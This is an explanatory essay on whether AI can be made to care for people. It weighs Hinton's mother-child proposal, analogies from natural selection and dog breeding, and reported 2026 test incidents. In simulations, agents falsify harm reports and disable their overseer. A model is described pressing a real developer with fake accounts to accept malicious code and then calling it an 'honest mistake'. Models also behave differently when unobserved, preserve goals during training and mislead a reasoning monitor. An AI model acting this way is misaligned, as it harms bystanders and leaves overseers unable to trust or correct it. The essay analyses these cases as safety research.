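Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, look for the cause of care in vulnerability. They argue that an agent with a body that can break and die has to keep its future options open, and that in a shared world those options depend partly on others staying alive and able to act. Such an agent could come to protect others as an extension of itself. But this care would last only while the agent needed them, and their approach starts by giving the machine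 a drive to stay alive, one of the two drives Hinton fears most.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation that comes closer to what Hinton has in mind. Its agents had to maintain their own well-being in three simple worlds. Some could observe a partner's internal state, while others had their own state tied to the partner's, so that the partner's distress became theirs. The agents helped only when the states were tied together. This fits Hinton's remark that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and it shows on a small scale that an agent can know about another's suffering without being moved by it.

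### Attempts to train and measure care

At Ai4, Hinton said it wasn't clear to him how anyone could build such instincts. In November 2025, when asked whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, began this work by asking how a machine might learn care, treating the machine as the child.

In Balogh's simulation, a "mother" network raises a "child" network in a tiny world where people get thirsty. When somebody asks for water, the child has two steps to bring it, and if the water is poisoned, the child must replace it first. The child can instead earn points from a task of its own, which Balogh likens to a video game that a child would rather keep playing. The mother blocks harmful choices, does the right thing in the child's place, and teaches it to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable the consequences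 are for the person affected. After the mother network leaves, the child may choose only actions that score at least a half. If there are none, it must choose from those with the highest score.

Balogh uses this veto because the child's other rewards can outweigh a penalty. If bringing water earns 3 points and harming someone loses 1,000, the child will harm someone to do its own task whenever that task earns more than 1,003.

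In the main trial, Balogh removed the mother, moved the child from a world of two people to one of four, and raised the network's reward for its own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the level that even a perfect carer couldn't have avoided. In another experiment, Balogh used further learning to blur the difference between a harmless reply and a hurtful one, and the protected networks still completed all 270 speaking tasks without using the hurtful word.

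In another version, the child learned what was acceptable from reports of harm and then gained the ability to falsify them. It falsified them at almost every step, and reported harm fell to zero while real harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level. Hinton fears something similar, which he calls the "Volkswagen effect" after the cars that cheated in emissions tests. In a further version, the child could switch its mother off during its upbringing, and doing so became its best choice once the reward for caring fell below about 82 percent of the reward for its own task.

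The successful runs don't test whether a caring machine would choose to keep caring, because Balogh's guarantees assume that the child can't tamper with the veto or the rule for updating it. People also supplied the definition of harm, and the child had a correct model of what its actions would do. Despite the maternal language, the veto is closer to LeCun's guardrails, because it stops the network from acting on some of its preferences. Hinton wants a machine whose preferences don't need to be blocked.

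Large language models show what at least looks like concern, though the best recent figures measure concern for other AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put models in the role of researchers working on other models. Anthropic's Claude voiced concern for the other model's welfare 45 percent of the time and acted to protect it 56 percent of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT were 21 and 36 percent, and Google's Gemini showed essentially no concern. Such large differences suggest that a developer's choices matter a lot. Claude also showed modestly more regard for another Claude than for other companies' models. This is far from kinship, but it matters to the mother comparison because a machine caretaker might also favour some of those in its care over others.

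### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared people and machines to a family, with the machines as the children rather than the parent. In *Mind Children* (1988), he called intelligent machines the children of our minds. They would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". Moravec looked forward to this and thought little need be lost, since the machines would carry human culture forward, and people who wanted to go along could have a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer. Hinton, who said at Ai4 that an AI that won't parent him will replace him, wants to prevent that replacement.

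Children are a less promising model than mothers for machines that would look after humans. Evolution favours caring for offspring over caring for parents, because offspring have their reproductive lives ahead of them. Many people look after their ageing parents, out of love, gratitude or custom, but hardly any other animals do.

Moravec's comparison also makes the end of humanity sound more natural than it would be. Parents grow old and die whatever their children do, and most are glad that their children will outlive them. But humanity has no natural lifespan, and its human children would fade away too.

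The comparison reverses the order of events, since people are making the machines and babies don't make their mothers. Hinton answers that we can build a motherly machine ourselves, as evolution produced caring mothers. But evolution acted on mammals for well over a hundred million years, and the lines of mothers who didn't care for their young died out.

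## Natural selection and dog breeding as models of AI training

A machine powerful enough to look after everyone could also get rid of everyone, so people's future would depend on what it wanted. Here, a machine wants an outcome if it steers towards it, whether or not it feels anything. Training will give machines their wants, as evolution gave mothers theirs. Pessimists compare training to natural selection, which produced people who care very little about spreading their genes, while many optimists compare it to dog breeding, which produced friendly dogs.

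A large language model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text that people have written. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction, then adjusts all of them slightly to improve it. After many repetitions, developers train the model further by rewarding it for answers that people or other models rate highly, or for completing tasks. Nobody writes a goal into the model at any stage. Training strengthens whatever inner workings led to the better answer, and developers mostly don't know what those workings are.

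### Sweet food and birth control

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants, yet people use contraception and eat sweets that are bad for them. They conclude that a machine trained to be helpful may likewise end up wanting something else.

Their online supplement to the book, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains how this happens. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts because it understood winter, hunger and reproduction, but that would take a sophisticated brain. A blind urge to hide nuts was much more likely to evolve, and it kept squirrels alive. Our ancestors also had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so they evolved a liking for sweetness, which usually went with nourishing food. On Clearer Thinking, Soares said that what people pursued differed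 little from what was good for them until they invented Oreos and Doritos.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI models may have picked up an urge to flatter in the same way. People gave high ratings to answers that pleased them, and the resulting models sometimes encourage users who are losing touch with reality. A model that aimed to help people would have received nearly the same ratings as one that aimed to make people say it helped, so training on those ratings couldn't reliably select the first goal over the second. A superintelligence would have many more ways to satisfy a slightly wrong goal, and on this view human extinction would be a side effect of pursuing it.

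In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the obvious objection that many people do want children. People compete for promotions and places at famous universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors. They also expect that most parents would eventually accept a safe treatment that replaced all the DNA in their child's cells with other molecules, if it prevented every disease and left the child's personality unchanged, because parents love their children and don't care about DNA. A machine might care about "friendliness" in an equally loose way, and be satisfied by something no human would recognise as friendly.

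The example works, though the child in it does very well. Natural selection made parents care about something close to what it selected for, and they still care about it after the new technology arrives. But in the analogy, people are in the position of the DNA rather than the child.

### How training differs from natural selection

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that natural selection and AI training are too different for one to be evidence about the other. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and its values diverge from ours, as happened when humans' abilities increased and their goals diverged from what natural selection favored. The essay won Quintin Pope a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

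Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to the removal of a bottleneck. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned dies with it. At two brain updates a second, a person makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection updates the genes once. When culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of their learning, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. Pope sees no similar gain available to AI developers, because they already put most of their computing power into one large model and keep the result. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a mistake that has little to teach other carmakers. He accepts that AI could still advance very fast by doing AI research, but expects developers to be able to experiment along the way.

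He applies similar reasoning to motives. Natural selection built a brain that learns from its own rewards in whatever surroundings it finds itself. A child who grows up with ice cream is therefore a new "training run", and she differs from a prehistoric child because she learned from different experiences. She learned in the same surroundings she lives in, so she is not an example of a trained system going wrong in new circumstances.

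Pope is right about ice cream, which nobody craves before tasting it. But the pleasure of sweetness came from natural selection, and it has persisted more or less unchanged into the modern world. Even if Pope is entirely right, his argument only removes a reason to expect trained machines to go wrong, and doesn't give us grounds to expect good behavior from them.

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, tried to supply one in their essay "AI is easy to control". In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, though he is much more pessimistic. Pope and Belrose call AIs "white boxes" because developers can read and change every parameter, which nobody can do with a brain. Developers also choose what a model learns from, and can run the same model repeatedly to see what it does.

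*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the parameters is very different from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reports the book's argument that nobody can read a person's DNA and predict how that person will behave, and that engineers know even less about how a model's parameters produce its behaviour. Part of the optimists' argument still holds, because gradient descent can change the parameters without anybody understanding them. But developers can't yet reliably look inside a model and confirm that the change produced the motive they intended.

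In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist argues that developers can also give far more detailed feedback than natural selection did. The only feedback in natural selection was which genes survived, so any odd drive that helped them survive could spread. Developers can supply billions of examples of what they want, which leaves much less room for odd drives. The optimist doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, but language models do it.

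Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from much the same difference. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that the human genome has about 3 billion letters, many of them repetitive, or roughly 750 megabytes. That leaves no room for a complete guide to when lying helps, and genes that made people care about honesty were a simple way to make them look honest. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so a model could learn to sound like a loyal friend in almost any situation without being one, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

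That may be true, but it weakens their original analogy. If the two processes differ so much that human kindness is little evidence about machine kindness, then human contraception is little evidence about machine disloyalty. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that rewarding behaviour never determines the motive behind it in either process. But this is an argument about training, and evolution only illustrates it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that people now have direct evidence of how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than the analogy.

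### Breeding friendly animals

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape training. If somebody bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expects they would probably stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not fail until ability was far beyond that range.

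Dogs are the usual example of breeding for friendliness. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) points out that breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and that people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Selection can also produce friendliness quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, using only the tamest in each generation. By the tenth generation, about 18 percent of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked their handlers like dogs.

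Breeders get what they select for, which may differ from what they had in mind. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* describes insects that researchers selected for small populations, which ate each other's larvae instead of breeding less. Farmers who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist replies that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about the selection pressure, and later work with hens supports this. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of hens instead of individual birds, and yearly deaths fell from 68 percent to 9 percent within a few generations. He could correct the mistake because the deaths were easy to notice.

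Pessimists can answer that dogs never became more capable than their breeders. A dog can't work out what the breeder is looking for, behave that way until it has puppies, and then stop. If a dog is dangerous, its owner can have it put down. Dog breeding therefore never tested whether friendliness lasts once the animal can outwit the breeder.

In the dialogue, the optimist expects that dogs bred for both loyalty and intelligence would stay roughly loyal as they overtook us, and would give people a share in their "hyperdog star empire". She would still rather leave the world to humans. Her prediction may be right, but a loyal dog's idea of a good life differs from ours. Superintelligent dogs might decide that the ideal owner throws balls all day, and find or make owners who are better at it.

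Christiano answers that developers can keep training an AI as its abilities grow and correct it at every stage, so they will never have to go from a stupid machine to a brilliant one in one step. This is the best reply to the point about dogs, but it works only if developers can see what needs correcting. Christiano grants that, above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive might behave well in training to preserve its influence. He also thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity.

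Selection can leave a trait in place if the selector can't perceive it. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, and being hunted by tigers hasn't changed that, so tigers have stayed bright orange. Similarly, if developers can't detect some feature of a machine's motives, their training won't remove it.

### Deceptive and feral machines

Selection also acts between models, because developers copy and build on some and abandon others. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this competition would favour selfish, power-seeking machines. Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which models to copy, they say, AI is domesticated and people can select against selfishness. They agree that it would be very dangerous if AIs had "gone feral" and begun to copy themselves and compete without supervision. They also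 warn that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight and may build some AIs to kill.

They consider whether a clever machine would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but object that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. But a machine with any goal its makers might remove has a reason to hide that goal, even if it has nothing to do with the machine's own survival. Selection can also favour deception without any prior plan. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AIs that design their successors while people decide which ones get resources. If fooling the evaluators adds to an AI's success on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.

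*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found something similar by treating safety testing as a form of selection. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well but had poor values. Combining better evaluators with changing tests reduced deception and improved both the models' scores and their real values, though neither measure was enough alone. The simulation can't show how good evaluators of a superintelligence would need to be.

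Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that AI is further from uncontrolled evolution than three of his critics suggest. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluators judge mainly by outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems in tests have already copied themselves without permission. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving on its own, because the line between controlled breeding and open competition is hard to enforce until somebody defines it.

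### If ants had aligned humans

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) that even if developers solved these problems and built a superintelligence that wanted to serve people, they might have no sensible way to tell it what to do. It would have options that no human could conceive of, and human concepts might fit those options badly. Conitzer can't give a direct example, because any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. He instead imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with ant interests, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

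The humans in the first memoir build bridges for ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their tasks. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals next to ant colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants, so ants that understood this would prefer to have no humans.

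The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent such schemes, and a fungus devastates the colonies each time. In one, the humans may study the fungus but must keep helping as before. In another, they may only give the ants information, much as Bengio and colleagues propose an AI that answers questions but doesn't act. In the third, they may use their knowledge only through actions that ants could recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide.

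The last two give the humans more freedom. In one, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so humans fill Mars and other planets with laboratories that protect the ants on Earth. The ants never go to space, even if they would have liked it. In the other, a council decides what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It has some ants accelerated almost to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. This resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would no longer be much like ants.

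In older stories about machines that follow instructions too literally, people can see afterwards what they should have asked for. The ants in this thought experiment could not understand an anteater farm even if somebody tried to explain it, so they couldn't learn from the mistake and ask for something better.

People have a large advantage over ants because they can follow explanations. Nobody in 1500 could have asked for a vaccine, but a patient machine could have taught many people roughly how one works. Conitzer accepts that his argument weakens if people could understand everything important with enough help. He doubts they could, and mentions that people still find quantum physics unintuitive after a century. But physicists use the theory to design lasers and computer chips, so people can make good decisions about things they don't grasp intuitively.

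His restricted helpers are also better than he suggests. Humans who led infected ants away would save some ants, and people might reasonably accept a machine that cured fewer diseases if they could follow what it did. Conitzer allows for this, provided that people admit what they are giving up. He also thinks present alignment methods may be valuable for less extreme machines, which could still be dangerous.

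### Who selects, and what happens next

| Case | Who selects | For what | With what feedback | In new circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection of humans | Nobody | Surviving descendants | Births and deaths over generations | People kept their old tastes and invented contraception |
| Dog breeding | People, who are far cleverer than dogs | Work, looks and temperament | The breeder's judgement of each litter | Most dogs stay friendly, but some go feral |
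| AI training | Developers, with growing help from AI | Predicting text, earning high ratings and finishing tasks | Small corrections to the parameters after each batch of examples | Developers can retrain the model if they notice a failure |
| Conitzer's ants | Ants, which are far less clever than people | Whatever ants can recognise as good for them | None on anything ants can't perceive | People do things that ants can't imagine |

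AI training has the most precise feedback of the four, which is a reason to prefer the optimists' model for today's systems. But the feedback is only as good as the developers' judgement, and they will find it harder to judge machines' work as the machines improve. Their position will become less like the dog breeder's and more like the ants'. Other AIs could slow this change by helping developers judge the work, if developers can trust them.

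The most important new circumstance is one in which a machine could take control and get away with it. Developers can stage that situation and retrain any model that tries to take control. A dog doesn't know when it is being tested, but a superintelligence might well be able to tell a staged opportunity from a real one. Passing the test would then show only that it knew it was being watched. If it took control when the opportunity was real, nobody would be able to retrain it.

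## What present AI systems and expert forecasts show

Some evidence about the two futures comes from observing present AI systems and asking well-informed people what they expect from later ones, rather than from analogies with conquistadors, horses or dogs. Most of the observed behaviour occurs in staged situations, but in July 2026 a model had an unplanned opportunity to harm strangers.

### An attack nobody asked for

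The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI systems, was measuring how well several models could hack. Each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately let the models reach the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

In a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to get the data by permitted means, so it targeted software maintained by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When an outsider warned that the change was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", made a show of correcting it, and tried again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The developer never approved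 the change, and AISI found no real harm.

This was the worst of several cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum reports 19 such actions across all seven models and 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

One benign explanation is that the model thought its targets were fictional. Hacking exercises often include invented people, and Mythos 5 called its targets "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers were still unsure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

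AISI then tested this reading in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious change and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it whether attacking would do harm.

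With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. With all 16 added, it still kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs.

So confusion doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. It could work out the right answer when somebody asked, but it didn't act on that answer. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid reason it gave for thinking the developer was fake, and every one favoured the conclusion that let it continue. In 90 percent of its answers, it treated a sign that the developer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the developer was fake. In 17 percent, it argued that no proper exercise would let it attack a stranger, so the person it was attacking couldn't be a stranger.

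Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They admit their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model and have to rely on what it wrote about its own thinking.

This is a small example of what pessimists have long argued, that an agent with a harmless goal may harm bystanders who are useful to it. It is a much weaker example of a machine seeking power, because Mythos 5 was trying to get into one simulated network, and nothing suggests that it would have tried to get anything else from the developer afterwards.

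### Looking for goals of the model's own

Anthropic had already investigated four similar incidents, which it assessed in September 2026. Testers told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave them access. The models broke into real systems. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as bad. This suggests such cases are rare, though in most of the recorded work the models presumably had little opportunity to do anything similar.

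The other models in these incidents behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. Anthropic says this may have been luck, because the model continued in most replays.

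Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which is harder to excuse as carelessness. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings and found weak evidence that it sometimes expressed more confidence than it had. Both findings make the model's explanations of itself less useful as evidence, though neither proves that it was lying.

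A finding from Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, comes closer to what pessimists mean by scheming. In October 2026 Apollo reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

This behaviour can also be read as benign. Hinton hopes for machines that would choose to keep caring about people, and a model that protects its developers' intentions is doing something somewhat similar. But Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that had misunderstood its developers would protect the wrong intentions, while its reasoning treated this as loyalty. Because the behaviour is only occasional, the finding is better evidence that models can reason this way than that the reasoning has much effect on how they act.

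### Do newer models behave better?

Optimists can point out that Anthropic's later models did much better. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. In each, a model had failed at a hacking exercise and could attack an uninvolved party instead.

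| Model | Runs | Tried to carry out the attack | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
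| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

The figure fell from 60 percent to almost nothing, and the reasons changed too. Anthropic has some evidence that training was responsible. When it added more exercises meant to teach good conduct, the resulting models showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. An experiment like this is more informative than a trend because it shows that developers can reduce the fault on purpose.

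AISI doubts that the figures show how much the models improved, because the later Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum points out that Anthropic and AISI agree that the newer models attacked less but disagree about why. Both explanations may be partly right. A model that suspects a test even in ordinary use might behave well there too, but only while the suspicion lasts.

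The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's imitation of the September case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The 30 percent is hard to interpret because the two newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

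By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's Astra attacked more often than either of its predecessors. Astra also stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have been treating the simulation as a game. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because that model held back mainly when it expected the attack to fail.

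### The wider record of good conduct

Companies test a model's behaviour before releasing it and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk report that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, though the model sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, as aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than every earlier Claude model.

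Weeks after its release, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code to a stranger. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The model's system card may have been accurate about the situations Anthropic tested. But a model can behave well on average and still behave very badly in a situation nobody thought to test, and those situations matter most if one failure could be permanent.

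Outside testers have found good behaviour as well. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases in four leading models. The test is well chosen because a machine that wanted to escape human control would have a reason to sabotage the research meant to control it. UK AISI later found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 sabotaged safety research unprompted, and that both refused to help with it much less often than earlier models had. But Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way, and AISI again couldn't rule out that the models knew they were being tested.

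Such studies are hard to do well. UK AISI explained in November 2025 that alignment tests examine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, whereas capability tests examine what it can do.

Studies of ordinary use avoid some of this difficulty, because the models aren't taking a test. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers analysed about 308,000 conversations in which Claude had to make a judgement of its own. Claude mostly expressed values such as helpfulness and transparency. It strongly resisted the user's values in about 3 percent of conversations, typically when the user wanted something harmful. This is decent evidence that training can produce considerate behaviour on a large scale, but not much evidence about motives.

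In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had more consistent preferences, but some of those preferences were ones no developer would have chosen, such as valuing lives in some countries more than lives in others. The result suggests that something like real values forms during training, which the optimists' case requires, but also that developers don't fully decide what those values are, which supports the pessimists.

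### From present models to a superintelligence

People could have switched off any of the models in these studies. None could have taken over the world, so none faced the most important choice, which is whether to do so. Pessimists conclude that good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how a model with that power would act. They can add that some models held back mainly because of practical obstacles, which greater ability removes. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks increased from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

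The same gap weakens the pessimists' evidence. Mythos 5 reasoned badly, and a superintelligence would presumably reason better, so one could reasonably expect it to notice that the developer was real and leave them alone.

That hope depends on better reasoning leading to better conduct, which didn't happen in this case. Mythos 5 already gave the right answer when asked directly, yet it gave more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models, so its extra ability did not make it judge the evidence more fairly. This is one model, and its successors reversed the pattern, so the result can't establish a general rule in either direction.

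Many optimists rely instead on Christiano's point that developers can keep correcting AI as it improves. The events of 2026 fit that quite well, since a serious failure became known within days, two organisations published investigations within three months, and newer Claude models did better.

Correcting an AI's failure requires somebody to notice it and survive it. Anthropic tested several of its monitoring systems on the earlier incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the surroundings were simulated. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's statement that its own systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately. That may well be true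 of present models, but a superintelligence would be much better at persuading monitors.

The record is therefore more reassuring if dangerous abilities arrive gradually. Developers will get a lot of practice on problems similar to the final one if machines pass through many stages at which they misbehave noticeably but can't do lasting damage. They will get much less if AI systems that do AI research compress those stages into a few months. Neither the incidents nor the good test results show which of these will happen.

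### What experts think the chances are

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10 to 20 percent within thirty years, and he gave the same range at the Ai4 conference in August 2025. He has also said that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he lowered it because other experts were less worried. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10 percent within a decade, although he judged current models low-risk. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than Hinton's range because it gives a similar risk over a third of the time.

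People who worry about AI are more likely to publish an estimate of its risk, so surveys are a useful check on individual forecasts. Katja Grace, who wrote about trading with ants, led the largest one for the research group AI Impacts in 2023. In it, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences responded. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within a hundred years.

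The answers depended on the question's wording. The median was 5 percent when the question allowed any AI-related cause of the outcome, but 10 percent when it specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The narrower question probably brought loss of control to mind. The survey can therefore show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 10 percent one.

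Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance of very good outcomes, which most discussions of these numbers leave out. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but most researchers evidently took both possibilities seriously. Among the optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones.

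A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. They exchanged arguments for months, and the institute rewarded persuasive ones. The figures below cover different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Who | Event | Probability |
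|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction caused by AI within thirty years | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment within a hundred years | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

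The superforecasters have the best forecasting record, which is a reason to take their low figure seriously. But that record covers questions that could be settled within a year or two, and they underestimated how fast AI would progress. On average they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. An AI did so in July 2025. When the institute looked back that year, it found that participants who had been more accurate about the near future were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others, so underestimating the speed of AI progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the danger.

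Later surveys have mostly asked different questions. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of about a thousand American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Superintelligence may be developed in that time, but the question didn't mention it, and many respondents were probably thinking about jobs and medicine.

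In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field tried to find out why they disagree about AI's risks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, others as an uncontrollable agent. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

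Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in 2026 that numbers like Hinton's are not science. He is right that nobody has measured them. There are no past superintelligences whose disasters could be counted, and there is no accepted theory for calculating a figure. Hinton had already called his 10 to 20 percent a gut feeling in a 2025 interview, based on the thought that people are still the ones building the machines and are fairly ingenious.

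Huang's objection doesn't make the risk small, however. Anyone who thinks companies can safely keep building more powerful systems is also relying on an estimate that isn't based on measurement. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent, which nobody calculated, is best read as a well-informed person's judgment that extinction is a real possibility but not the most likely outcome.

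## What the analogies have in common and where they fail

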